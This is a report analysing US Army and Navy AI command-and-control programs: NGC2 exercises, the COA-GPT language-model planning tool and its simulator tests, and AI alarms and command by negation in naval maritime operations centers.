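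The most relevant test for mission command came when simulated jamming cut a cavalry squadron of several hundred soldiers off from the division's cloud. The squadron kept tracking the battle, found the simulated jammer without using a satellite feed and destroyed it with mortars. Its data then synchronized with the division's again. Ivy Sting 5, which finished by the end of March, covered 35 "mission threads", or complete tasks such as resupply or casualty evacuation. Ellis had expected 12 or 13 in the autumn.

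Army testers wrote a generally favorable report on an Ivy Sting exercise held in January and February 2026. According to GAO's summary, they saw progress in all four layers, including the AI applications, and found the transport layer resilient, though the exercise did not push it to full capacity. They left some of the harder questions for later events, including how the data layer and the cloud work together over poor connections and how vulnerable the system is to attack.

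The 25th Infantry Division ran a parallel series, Lightning Surge, with software from a team led by Lockheed Martin. The February artillery mission in Hawaii was part of Lightning Surge 2, which also checked that NGC2 could exchange data with the old artillery system, since other forces in the Pacific still use it. Lightning Surge 3, in May, linked sensors, artillery and airspace management across Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines.

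The same month, the 4th Division held Ivy Mass, its first division-scale exercise with NGC2. An armored brigade and a Stryker brigade, supported by another Stryker brigade, fought a live opposing force across two Colorado training areas. Meanwhile, a red team attacked their networks and jammed their signals. Bailey and Walker list a shorter average time from sensor to decision among the goals but give no result for it.

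In late July, about 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 to the Mojave Desert for Project Convergence Capstone 6, a 10-day exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The exercise exposed problems that smaller events had not. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that equipment overheated, connections failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water. They also found uses for the live location tracking and some of the AI applications.

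### "Functional but not optimized"

At the end of the desert exercise, Ellis called NGC2 "functional but not optimized", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Army nevertheless announced on July 29 that it was ready to extend the system to more units. Officials told DefenseScoop that some components might not go forward, such as duplicate applications and hardware that performed poorly, but did not name any.

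By then the Army had made its most important software choice. The U.S. Army announced that on June 22 it established a common data baseline, a single version of the data layer for both divisions, and put Anduril in charge with Palantir and Raft as partners. Lockheed Martin continued to lead the work at the 25th Division, but on top of Anduril's data layer. *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Army wanted both divisions on the baseline by the end of 2026.

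A common baseline makes sense because two divisions with incompatible data layers would have recreated the problem that NGC2 was supposed to solve. It also makes other companies' applications depend on a layer that one contractor leads. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army chose nine companies in October to build applications for it, at a cost of $93.6 million for the first year.

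GAO criticizes the Army's planning more than the technology. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps, the headquarters above divisions, by the end of fiscal 2032. But when GAO reviewed the plan, the Army had no schedule showing which units would get the system each year after 2027, and no estimate of the program's lifetime cost. Equipping the 4th Division alone costs more than $1 billion. At that price, 11 divisions would cost over $11 billion, not counting the corps or upkeep, although lighter divisions will probably cost less than armored ones. The Pentagon agreed to produce a schedule and a cost estimate.

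Units will receive different parts of the system. III Armored Corps in Texas is receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers for now (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*), so it will have better radios and computers but little of the AI. I Corps, which is responsible for the Pacific, is to get all four layers. Its commander said in October that finishing by the end of fiscal 2027 depends on funds (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The size of the funding request is unclear. Ceder gives $904 million for fiscal 2027, while DefenseScoop gives nearly $4 billion, perhaps because the larger figure includes more of the equipment.

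The British Army's ASGARD project is narrower than NGC2. It connects sensors, AI software and weapons so that troops can find and strike targets quickly, but it does not try to replace the army's whole network. British soldiers used it in Estonia in May 2025 during a NATO exercise, and the Ministry of Defence said it cut the time for targeting decisions from hours to minutes. Like most of the American claims, this one is about speed, not accuracy. The ministry plans to build on ASGARD with a "digital targeting web" that connects all the British services. Concentrating on strikes let the British field a system within months. The Americans also began with artillery, but they have since added supply, medical evacuation and airspace control, which makes NGC2 slower and more expensive to build but more useful to a commander who has to manage more than strikes.

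### Who can see the data

Sharing data widely creates a security problem. In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Army memo from early September that rated the NGC2 prototype "very high risk". The memo warned that the Army could not control who saw what, track what users did or confirm that the software was secure. Any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance. The Army had also not assessed the security of some applications from outside companies, one of which had 25 severe flaws.

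The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of the service's process for finding and fixing such weaknesses. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot. Both replies are plausible for a prototype, since testing is meant to find flaws. At the Ivy Sting 2 briefing, Joseph Welch, the civilian then leading NGC2, said that security accreditation for new tools now took days, down from nearly a year. This is an improvement if the checks are as thorough as before, but faster approval would not by itself resolve the problem of unassessed software described in the memo.

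The problem is especially awkward for mission command, because the doctrine calls for getting information to the lowest possible level so that junior leaders can act on it. If a forward observer's device can open all of the division's data, an enemy who captures the device may be able to open it too. Limiting each user to the data they need reduces that danger, but someone then has to predict what data a captain will need when the plan fails.

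### A commander who sees everything

A different worry is that a general who can watch each company on a screen may start to command it directly. The Army's manual quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, as saying that the advantage a commander expects from constant personal intervention is "largely illusory". Such a commander takes over other people's work, does it badly and runs out of time for his own.

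The Army's training command has made AI's effect on mission command an official research question. Air University's *Mission Command* web page summarizes relevant papers by officers. In one, Maj. Salvatore Corrado describes how mission command might erode. When a junior commander departs slightly from what superiors expect, the superiors, who are watching the data feed, feel compelled to step in. After enough interventions, the junior commander loses the habit of deciding alone. Capt. Stephanie Albanese argues that the old reason for delegating to the front line weakens once senior officers have the same information. Capt. Elizabeth McLamb is more hopeful, because AI could also let subordinates generate and compare plans far faster, provided that senior commanders explicitly give them the authority to act. These papers offer arguments rather than experimental evidence, but Corrado's account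 is believable because it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions.

Matei and Reed accept that full visibility may tempt leaders to "hover over every tactical decision". They propose a deliberately uneven flow of information, in which detailed reports go up, short statements of intent and a few relevant facts come down, and subordinates keep the freedom to choose how to act. In the first stage, condensation, software turns the mass of video, messages and sensor readings from the field into organized records. In the second, distillation, AI draws from those records only what a particular commander needs. For example, instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander gets one message that the main supply route is compromised, with a recommended alternative.

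This is a good answer to information overload. Matei and Reed cite research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. NGC2 already works a little like this. Ellis says he can look up what he needs in the software without holding an hour-long staff meeting, which presumably saves his subordinates time as well.

It does less to prevent micromanagement. In the framework, higher headquarters still has access to the whole battlefield and can now search it more easily, so it may be more tempted to intervene. Distillation can also leave out options, as the list in the truck example omitted the patrol. A captain at the destroyed bridge who receives a single recommended route would at least need a way to open the reports behind it.

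The measurements that Matei and Reed propose would not reveal either problem. Three track the volume of data and the speed of processing and decisions. The fourth, user trust, measures how often commanders adopt the AI's recommendations, so an officer who accepts every one without checking would get a perfect score. The squadron that fought on through the jamming at Ivy Sting 4 showed that it could operate alone, but its superiors had no means of interfering, so the exercise did not test whether they would. A better test would leave the connection working and count how often headquarters overruled subordinates and how often it was right.

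## COA-GPT: drafting an army plan with a language model

NGC2 brings information to a headquarters faster, but officers still have to turn it into a plan. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an Army paper on large-scale combat, Harrell (2026) estimates that this takes a division's planners about two days. COA-GPT, an experimental system from the Army Research Laboratory, uses a language model to draft courses of action (COAs) in seconds. Laboratory researchers Goecks and Waytowich (2024) described the first version in *COA-GPT*, and the laboratory took a newer one into the field in July 2026.

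### The seven steps of an Army plan

The U.S. Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process. Its *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides the process into seven steps. The table lists these steps alongside the role of the 2024 version of COA-GPT.

| Step | What the staff does | What COA-GPT does | What stays with the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | Gathers documents and sets a timetable | Nothing | Initial guidance |
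| 2. Mission analysis | Works out tasks, limits, risks and gaps in knowledge | Nothing; users supply the results | The mission statement and the intent |
| 3. COA development | Drafts one or more plans | Drafts and redrafts | Which options to rule in or out |
| 4. COA analysis | War-games each plan against the enemy's likely moves | Runs the plan in a simulator | How much risk to accept |
| 5. COA comparison | Scores the plans against set criteria | Supplies three measurements | The criteria and their weights |
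| 6. COA approval | Presents the plans | Nothing | The decision |
| 7. Orders production | Writes and sends the detailed order | Nothing | Signing the order |

COA-GPT mainly speeds up the third step and helps somewhat with the fourth and fifth. Its output still needs much more detail to become an order. The U.S. Army guide describes a COA as a broad potential solution that does not replace the detailed order subordinates need.

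In the 2024 version, the simulation ran after the commander had approved a plan. The Army's process puts the war game before approval, so that the commander knows how each plan might fail before choosing one. Harrell writes that divisions in exercises often go from developing a plan to targeting without war-gaming it. Faster drafting could make that shortcut more tempting. Moving the simulation before approval should be easy, and it would give a hurried staff at least a rough test.

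### From prompt to plan

Goecks and Waytowich did not train a new model. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, along with a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and put everything the model needed to know about the mission into its prompt. The prompt contained:

- the model's role, as an assistant that helps commanders develop plans;
- doctrine, in a few sentences that list forms of maneuver, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the basic offensive and defensive tasks;
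- the mission, which was to cross a river, destroy all enemy forces and seize an objective;
- the terrain, including the names and coordinates of four bridges;
- the type and exact position of every friendly and enemy unit;
- in some runs, a satellite image with the units marked on it.

The model returns a structured file that both people and programs can read. It contains the plan's name, an overview of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. Each command is either to move to a point and fight whatever the unit meets on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

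The model has to explain in the overview why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the alternatives, which are four of the Army's five tests for a valid COA. This explanation is the model's own argument for the plan, not an independent check.

Other software turns the file into arrows on a map with a short summary. A planner reviews both and types a comment, and the model writes a new version in response. Once the planner approves the plan, a program translates each command into an instruction for the simulator.

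### The 2024 test

The simulator was StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game that Army researchers had adapted to represent an armored attack, Operation TigerClaw. Sixteen friendly units, nine of them armor, had to fight their way across a river against 17 enemy units. The enemy ground units went to fixed positions around three crossings and fired at anything within range, while the one enemy aviation unit flew a set patrol.

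A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge.

Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with programs that had learned the scenario by reinforcement learning (trial and error over many simulated battles). The strongest started from one human demonstration and trained on 112,000 battles. A human expert also played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and each plan ran ten times.

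Given only text and no human comments, COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the reinforcement-learning programs. The version that also received the map image merely matched them. Comments from a planner raised the scores and made them more consistent, and the best version scored 3.4 percent below the human expert. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units.

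This was a good result in early 2024 for a general-purpose model with no training on the scenario. The researchers suggest that the losses were high because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert and the other programs could give new orders throughout. Real subordinates would adapt as the battle changed, so the test may have overstated the losses the plans would lead to.

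The scoring partly hid those losses. When bridge crossings are equal, a plan that destroys 15 enemy units and loses seven of its own scores the same as one that destroys 12 and loses four. The Army's staff guide says that criteria are almost never equally important and has the commander adjust their weights.

The gains from human comments are also hard to interpret, because every plan received the same two comments. The first told the model to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second told it to assign only the scouts to one bridge and split the remaining ground force into two groups to advance on the enemy's two artillery units. With these two comments, the human planner had dictated most of the plan. The higher scores are therefore good evidence that the model could follow instructions, but weaker evidence that it could plan.

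Vincenzo Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, argues more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) that COA-GPT's scoring assumes that the position of every unit is known and that every action has a clear, measurable effect. He compares its count of enemy losses to the body counts of the Vietnam War, which American leaders mistook for progress. A plan that goes around the enemy could score worse than one that fights through. This criticism mostly concerns the simulator and the scoring, and researchers could address part of it by hiding some enemy units and changing the scoring weights. Morale and a battle's effect on people living nearby would be harder to score.

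### What the 2026 version added

The newer version of COA-GPT was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, the desert exercise that also tested NGC2. The main public account is the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

Leaders at several levels can now show the system what they want by sketching on a shared map, using an interface developed with Hyssos Tech. In 2024, a planner had to type the name and coordinates of a bridge. Drawing an arrow is quicker and makes a mistake about the location less likely. The arrow does not convey the purpose of the move, so a commander still has to put the intent into words.

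The drawings serve as instructions for "agentic AI", but the announcement does not specify which tasks the agents do. Separate research suggests that using several agents might help. In *IFPV* (2026), a group of agents turned a commander's intent into detailed actions, and a simulated opponent tested those actions. Mission success was 19.4 percent higher than when a language model wrote the plan in a single step, though this test was also a simulation.

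The new version also has a "plug-and-play" design, so researchers can swap components without rebuilding the system. The language model is presumably one of these components, which would let the laboratory replace GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date. But test results for one model may not hold for the next, so the system needs new tests after each swap.

The laboratory does not appear to have published results from the exercise, so there is no public evidence of how good the new version's plans were or how often soldiers rejected them.

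### Two plans and a weak bridge

A hypothetical mission shows how a planner might work with such a system. A battalion must take a hill east of a river by 6 a.m. It has two tank companies, a company of infantry in light armored vehicles, and mortars. The enemy holds the north bridge in strength, while the south bridge, ten kilometers away, is almost unguarded. The system returns two plans:

- *Front Door*: the mortars shell the north bridge, and then the tanks force a crossing there with the infantry behind them.
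- *Side Door*: the infantry and mortars keep the defenders busy at the north bridge while the tanks cross the south bridge and attack the hill from behind.

The staff runs both plans in the simulator before anyone approves one. Front Door loses nine vehicles and Side Door loses three, so Side Door looks better. Then the battalion's engineer points out that the south bridge can carry only 40 tons, while each tank weighs about 70. The limit was in an engineer report that nobody had added to the prompt, and the simulator treats all bridges as equally strong.

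The planner types that no tanks may use the south bridge. In the redraft, the infantry crosses there and attacks the northern defenders from behind, while the tanks fire across the river and cross once the north bridge is clear. This solves the weight problem, but the tanks are now firing toward their own infantry and need a signal to stop firing. The 2024 version's two commands could not express such a signal, so the staff would have to add it when writing the order.

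### Which steps take seconds

The U.S. Army announcement says COA-GPT is designed to cut planning "from days or hours to seconds". In 2024, Goecks and Waytowich made the narrower claim that a first draft took seconds and a final course of action (COA) took a few minutes once the commander's comments were included. Those times do not cover most of the seven steps in the Army's military decision-making process.

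The staff guide's rule of thumb assigns 30 to 35 percent of planning time to the first two steps, 15 to 20 percent to COA development, 30 to 35 percent to analysis, comparison and approval, and 15 to 20 percent to the order. If a headquarters has 24 hours to plan, instant drafting saves about four or five of them. Even if analysis, comparison and approval also took no time, which would leave the commander no time to decide, the first two steps and the order would still take 11 to 13 hours.

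Saving four or five hours would still be useful, because the Army wants a headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest for subordinates to prepare. A staff that is very short of time may develop only one COA. Faster drafting would let it consider a second, though it would then have to war-game both.

One brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI for almost the opposite steps. Three of its staff officers, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describe an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in which AI tools picked out tasks and deadlines from the division's order. A planner then talked through the brigade's plan for 20 minutes, and half an hour later the staff had a draft order in the correct format. The staff worked out the COA themselves, standing at a map. Each complete order took about 23 hours, which the three officers consider much faster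 than most brigades manage under such conditions.

The three officers argue that humans should continue to develop COAs because the work depends on imagination, knowledge of the ground and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. They did not ask the AI for a rival plan, so their exercise cannot show whether humans or the AI would have produced the better one. The Air Force has since made that comparison in its own experiments. The officers' approach also gives staffs practice in planning. Kuczynski (2023) points out in *Military Decision-Making Process* that staffs need time and practice to master the process. Officers who rarely draft a plan may also become worse at finding the flaws in one.

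Checking the output also takes time. The brigade's tools produced wrong unit designations, made-up names for control measures (the lines and points that coordinate units on a map), and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they verified the output before trusting it.

Automating mission analysis as well might bring the largest saving, but current models do it unreliably. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *MA-Bench*, using the version of mission analysis that the US services share for joint planning. Each model wrote a brief from ten to twelve documents about a fictional crisis, and an AI judge graded the brief against requirements set by experts. The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements whose answers were stated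 in a single document, but only 33 percent of those that called for inference.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human staffs for comparison, and a real staff might also fall well short of a perfect score. A human team needs a week or more to write a brief, so even an imperfect draft could save several days. But about six in ten of the models' failures were omissions, which are hard to notice because nothing on the page is wrong. If the analysis leaves out the 40-ton limit on the south bridge, a plan that sends tanks across that bridge will look sound on the map and in the simulator.

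## The US Navy's maritime operations centers

The Navy plans in much the same steps as the Army, but its commanders delegate differently. A captain at sea often tells the admiral what the ship is about to do and then does it unless the admiral objects. The Navy calls this command by negation, and it resembles having a human on the loop. The Navy is also adding AI to its fleet commanders' headquarters.

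### The center ashore and the commander afloat

The Navy assigns its forces to numbered fleets, such as the Fifth Fleet in the Middle East. A fleet commander works through one of ten maritime operations centers (MOCs), headquarters that are usually on land. The U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025) explains that a MOC borrows people from the staff's permanent departments, such as intelligence and logistics, and puts them into mixed teams. One team runs current operations, maintains the common operating picture and alerts the commander to important changes. Another plans for things that might go wrong, and a third works on the next phase of the campaign.

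Smith (2025), a Navy lieutenant, argues in *MOC Intelligence Professionals Enable Decision Advantage for the High-End Fight* that the maritime operations center should become the fleet commander's "primary warfighting platform", not just a coordination hub, because likely enemies now have better surveillance and more accurate long-range weapons. In its 2024 Navigation Plan, which Seapower quotes, the Navy promised to treat and fund the centers like weapon systems.

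A composite warfare commander, usually the admiral in charge of a carrier strike group, divides command by type of threat instead of by area. One subordinate handles air and missile defense, another handles strikes on land targets, and others deal with submarines and surface ships. A single destroyer may serve several of these subordinates at once, with its missiles assigned to air defense and its sonar to finding submarines. The Navy developed this system in the 1970s, when it expected the Soviets to attack from the air, the surface and underwater at the same time.

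### "Unless otherwise directed"

The naval signal for command by negation is UNODIR, short for "unless otherwise directed". For example, a destroyer's captain might see a freighter slow down in a shipping lane, where it could be laying mines. The captain reports that, unless otherwise directed, the destroyer will approach at 2 p.m. and send a helicopter to look. The admiral may know about a secret operation nearby and cancel the flight, but if no answer comes, the helicopter takes off.

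Joint doctrine treats command by negation as the naval form of mission command. Gen. Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in 2012 that the services' different terms were "simply phrasing choices that express the same idea". Schaub (2017), an Army major writing at the Naval War College, disagrees in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*. Schaub argues that mission command lets a force succeed with less information, while command by negation requires the superior to have enough information to recognize a subordinate's mistake. That takes constant reporting over a network an enemy can attack. Schaub adds that the constant possibility of a veto implies distrust, so subordinates don't get into the habit of acting on their own.

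Schaub overstates the case in calling command by negation a "default approval requirement", since the destroyer's captain doesn't have to wait for approval. But the point about information is good, and Virgadamo (2019) puts it more precisely in *Doctrinal Shortfalls in Navy Mission Command*: the method assumes that a superior can observe what subordinates are doing and can get a veto to them.

Virgadamo, a Navy lieutenant commander, also criticizes the wording of naval orders. Navy manuals use the terms "destroy", "neutralize" and "reduce" for action against a threat but don't define the difference between them. Army and Marine Corps doctrine does. A captain ordered to neutralize a coastal radar may not know whether jamming it for an hour is enough. The captain can ask if the radio is working, which may be why the Navy has managed without the definitions.

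Command by negation lets subordinates act without waiting for permission, while their commander keeps a veto. One argument for it is historical. Long distances and poor communications forced captains to decide for themselves, and according to Navy doctrine, that experience created a culture of independent command. A veto also suits a force with a few very valuable ships. Aircraft, missiles and submarines share a small space around a carrier, and two warfare commanders may want the same destroyer, so it helps if someone who can see the whole group can stop a bad move.

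Virgadamo also cites some experimental support from a Swedish National Defence College study in which people directed units to put out simulated fires. Command by negation worked better overall than giving detailed orders. But when a commander had many units and little time, every method did equally badly. The result may not carry over to naval combat, where an enemy can jam radios and set traps.

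### What AI does in the center

Large merchant ships broadcast their identity, position and course so that other ships can avoid them. A crew can switch the broadcast off or falsify it, so a center also needs radar, satellite images and intercepted signals. Fusion software combines these reports into one track per ship, which makes a radar contact with no matching broadcast stand out. Other software compares each track with normal traffic and flags odd behavior, such as a tanker that stops far from any port or a fishing boat that crosses a bay in a straight line at 25 knots.

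Vice Adm. George Wikoff, then commander of US naval forces in the Middle East, said in a speech that AI is "foundational" to finding bad actors among thousands of innocent mariners (U.S. Naval Forces Central Command, *Wikoff*, 2024).

By April 2026, the centers were using AI in three areas, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026). AI combines large amounts of data for analysts and generates courses of action by modeling possible responses to an enemy's moves. The third area is "machine-level autonomy", in which computers exchange data directly to trigger automated sequences of events. These could range from updating a map to pointing a sensor.

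Capt. Christi Montgomery of Naval Information Forces, the command that trains and equips the centers, wants AI to serve as an "orchestration" layer that shows how combat, weather, fuel, supplies and people affect each other. For example, one destroyer might be three hours from the suspicious freighter but low on fuel, with the nearest tanker a day's sailing in the opposite direction, while another is five hours away with full tanks. Ranking the ships by arrival time alone would put the first destroyer on top, but including fuel might favor the second. Staff can work this out for two ships, but it becomes much harder for forty ships whose fuel and repair status change daily.

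Much of the data for this comes through Project Overmatch, which the Navy started in October 2020 to speed up commanders' decisions and make communications harder to disrupt. Overmatch has its own version of Maven, which shows vessels around the world on one display, overlaid with current data on ships' readiness and supplies. Chen (2025) reports in *Commercial Tech Partnerships Drive Unprecedented Progress for Project Overmatch and Navy Capability* that the software went from concept to use in eight weeks. The project has also asked companies for AI that can merge the centers' data streams.

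More than 80 ships were deploying with Overmatch tools by January 2026, according to *Anticipating the Future Fight* (Chen, 2026). That is more than a quarter of the Navy's battle force, which had 291 ships in May. Overmatch updates its software continuously, like the apps on a phone, whereas traditional programs take four to six years to deliver a system. Those programs also come with thorough training, which Overmatch tools often lack. Overmatch's fielding lead, Cmdr. Rebecca Adams, listed "the lack of robust training" among the risks the Navy has to accept. Her team has trained 590 sailors on five systems and wrote eight courses in 2025. Faster delivery is an advantage in a war, but sailors who have just received a tool may know how to use it without knowing how often it is wrong.

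### Nineteen true alarms and a hundred false ones

A calculation shows why the error rate matters. Suppose a center is tracking 10,000 ships, of which 20 are hostile. Its detector catches 95 percent of the hostile ships and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, a far lower false alarm rate than that of the launcher detector in the truck example.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
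| Hostile | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | about 119 | about 9,881 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of about 119 alarms, or 16 percent, are correct. This share is about the same as on the coast road because hostile ships are much rarer than launchers were.

The alarms are still useful to the watch officer, who has to respond to them. An alarm raises the probability that a given ship is hostile from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 6, which is high enough to justify a closer look but far too low to justify firing.

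If the fleet's aircraft can inspect 60 ships a day, checking every alarm takes two days, and a ship moving at 15 knots covers 720 nautical miles in that time. The officer therefore has to choose which alarms to check first, perhaps starting with ships that are close to the carrier or heading toward it.

False alarms can also wear down the officer's attention. If the alarms arrive in random order, there is about a one in six chance that the first ten are all false. An officer who has just sent aircraft to look at ten innocent fishing boats may not hurry to check the eleventh. An officer who doesn't know the error rate may make the opposite mistake and believe a display that labels all 119 ships "hostile". A label such as "unusual movement, about 1 in 6 hostile" would be more accurate, but the figure depends on knowing roughly how many hostile ships there are, which nobody knows in a war.

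Engineers can make the detector stricter. Suppose a new setting wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless ships but catches just 70 percent of the hostile ones. The center then gets 14 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so most alarms are right, but it misses six hostile ships instead of one. The better setting depends on what a missed ship could do. Missing six smugglers during a routine patrol may be tolerable, but missing six minelayers in a narrow strait would be a disaster. The fleet commander should decide which risk to accept, but the setting could easily be a default that a contractor chose months earlier.

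A second source of evidence helps more than a stricter setting. If another detector with the same error rates checks the 119 flagged ships, about 18 hostile ships and only one harmless one remain flagged. This assumes, as with the truck, that the two detectors' errors are independent. A helicopter crew looking at the ship's deck is more likely to provide independent evidence than a second program that relies on the same missing broadcast.

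The calculation also treats the detector's misses as random. A competent enemy will study what triggers alarms and behave like ordinary traffic, so the hostile ship that the detector misses may well be the most dangerous of the twenty.

Navy officers are aware of the general problem. In *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center*, Posey, a Navy commander who teaches at the Army War College, calls for tools that "augment, not replace, human judgment" and lists bias, failures of context and misinterpretation among AI's main weaknesses. Posey wants people to arrive for duty already trained in these limits. That training would be most useful if it included the error rates of the particular detector in use.

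### The manual and the 2026 strategy

A common manual could set rules for such alarms across the fleets. Early in 2026, Vice Adm. Mike Vernazza, the commander of Naval Information Forces, said an updated operations center manual would come out that year. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy to Codify Data-Driven Warfare in Upcoming MOC Manual* reports that the manual will standardize the ten centers and introduce AI for predictive analysis and administrative work. Vernazza also saw uses for AI in planning current and future operations. The Navy does not appear to have released the manual publicly, so it is unclear whether it covers error rates or limits what software may do without approval. Vernazza wants all ten centers fully certified by 2027, according to MeriTalk (2026).

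Navy doctrine writers are trying out the technology themselves. *Navy Warfare Development Center Hosts 9th Annual Doctrine and Lessons Learned Workshops* (Delossantos, 2026) describes sessions in April on using language models to refine doctrine, run wargames and assess operations.

The Navy's main public statement on AI is the Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence, which the department announced on July 14, 2026. Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed the seven-page document, which covers the Navy and the Marine Corps. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), Cao writes in the foreword that naval forces defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies that year.

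The strategy's central idea is a five-stage loop, the "Bits2Effects Cycle". Suppose a new type of drone attacks a destroyer:

1. The ship's sensors automatically record the attack.
2. The ship sends the data to a place with enough computing power to process it.
3. Software marks how secret the data are and who may see them.
4. Engineers use the data to improve the program that recognizes drones.
5. The Navy tests the update and sends it to the fleet, and the results go back into the first stage.

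Each stage depends on the one before, so the Navy can look for the slowest stage and fix it. The third may well be the slowest. The Navy's AI chief told Breaking Defense (2025) that sharing data would not work in real time "if we have humans that are reading security classification guides". MeriTalk reports that the strategy calls for an automated classification tool by the end of March 2027. An error in that tool could keep a warning from a ship that needs it or send a secret to someone who shouldn't have it.

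The main measure of success is "mean time to effect", the average time from recording new data to producing a result in the field. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* quotes the strategy's argument that in a long war, the force that learns faster "will dominate its enemy". This is plausible when an enemy changes its drones every few weeks. But the measure tracks only speed, so an update that doubled the detector's false alarms would score well if it reached the ships quickly. The fifth stage includes testing, so the Navy could easily report accuracy as well as speed.

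The strategy also adopts the Pentagon's January position that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. It creates an AI War Council, due by the end of December 2026, which will set priorities and pre-approve wartime changes to the rules on sharing data, classifying it and deploying AI. Deciding these things in peacetime is sensible, because an admiral under attack has little time to rewrite security rules. But the council will have to approve the changes before anyone knows what the war will look like or how well the tools will work in it.

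The department's summary of its strategy, *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Navy, 2026), lists six goals, including a plan to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". None addresses which decisions a commander must make personally. Delegating these determinations fits the Navy's traditions, but a junior office that approves a tool for one ship may not realize that other headquarters rely on the tool's output.

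### Command by negation for software

Navy officials mostly describe AI in the centers as decision support, but command by negation could also let it initiate actions. A program could notify the watch officer that it will send a drone to look at a flagged ship in ten minutes unless otherwise directed. The officer would be on the loop, able to veto the action in a way every naval officer already understands.

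The idea is attractive for a task like this because an unnecessary drone flight wastes only some fuel, and the officer can recall the drone. If the program had to wait for approval of every flight, the officer might spend the whole watch approving flights and have no time to study the few ships that matter.

But the comparison with a human subordinate is weaker than it looks. An admiral who lets a captain proceed usually knows the captain's record, has discussed the mission with them and can expect them to notice if the order no longer makes sense. The captain also answers for the result and can lose the command. Even a program with an excellent test record can fail in conditions the tests never covered. Nobody can hold the program responsible, so the officer who stays silent or the commander who approved the arrangement has to answer for what it does.

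Volume is another difference. A captain might send a few important UNODIR messages in a day, so silence from the admiral probably means consent. A detector could announce 119 intended actions at once. An officer with ten minutes to review them all would have about five seconds for each, and silence may only mean that the officer hasn't read the message. In the Swedish experiment, command by negation lost its advantage under similar conditions, when a commander had many units and little time.

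The Navy could limit the number of announcements, have software group similar ones, and count silence as consent only for actions that people can undo. Sending a drone, requesting another satellite picture or moving a fuel delivery would generally qualify, but an attack would not. A program that selected a ship and fired on it after ten minutes of silence would be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and would ordinarily need the full senior review. The exemption for supervised ship defenses, such as Aegis, is meant for attacks that leave only seconds to react, and there is usually more time to respond to a freighter that may be laying mines.

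### When the satellite links fail

The Navy expects an enemy to jam or destroy its communications. Ships also sometimes turn off their transmitters, because a radio signal can reveal their position. A UNODIR ("unless otherwise directed") message could therefore reveal the position of the ship that sends it.

Once the link is gone, command by negation no longer works as designed. The admiral can't see the destroyer approach the freighter and can't stop the helicopter. The captain can no longer take silence as agreement, or even as a sign that the message arrived, and has to rely on the last orders and the commander's intent, which is how mission command works. Virgadamo argues that this settles much of the debate over which method is better, because centralized control may be unavailable. Losing the link also makes the missing definitions more serious, since a captain who is unsure what "neutralize"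 means can no longer ask.

Adm. Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, accepts this view of future war. In *On the Posture of the United States Navy*, Caudle (2026) told senators that victory would require people who can carry out a commander's intent when communications are degraded. He also said recent combat had shown that "decision advantage matters more than perfect information".

The Navy plans to keep computing power and data close to the people who need them. Local computers at the centers are to keep essential programs running until the cloud is available again. The Navy is also studying portable centers, ranging from a few hard cases that fit on an aircraft to seven shipping containers with a full set of equipment. These would be harder to find than a headquarters building and would give a fleet a backup if an enemy destroyed its main center. The strategy also calls for shipboard language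 models and AI agents that work when communications are jammed or cut, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

Software on a disconnected ship can keep running with outdated information. If the destroyer loses its link at noon, its display may still show a friendly frigate 40 miles to the north at 6 p.m., although the frigate has since sailed 90 miles. The destroyer's own radar can correct nearby tracks, but not those beyond its range. The ships' versions of the common operating picture gradually diverge, and AI on two ships may recommend conflicting actions that are each reasonable given that ship's data. It would help if the display showed the age of each track and the AI assistant warned when its fuel or position data were hours old.

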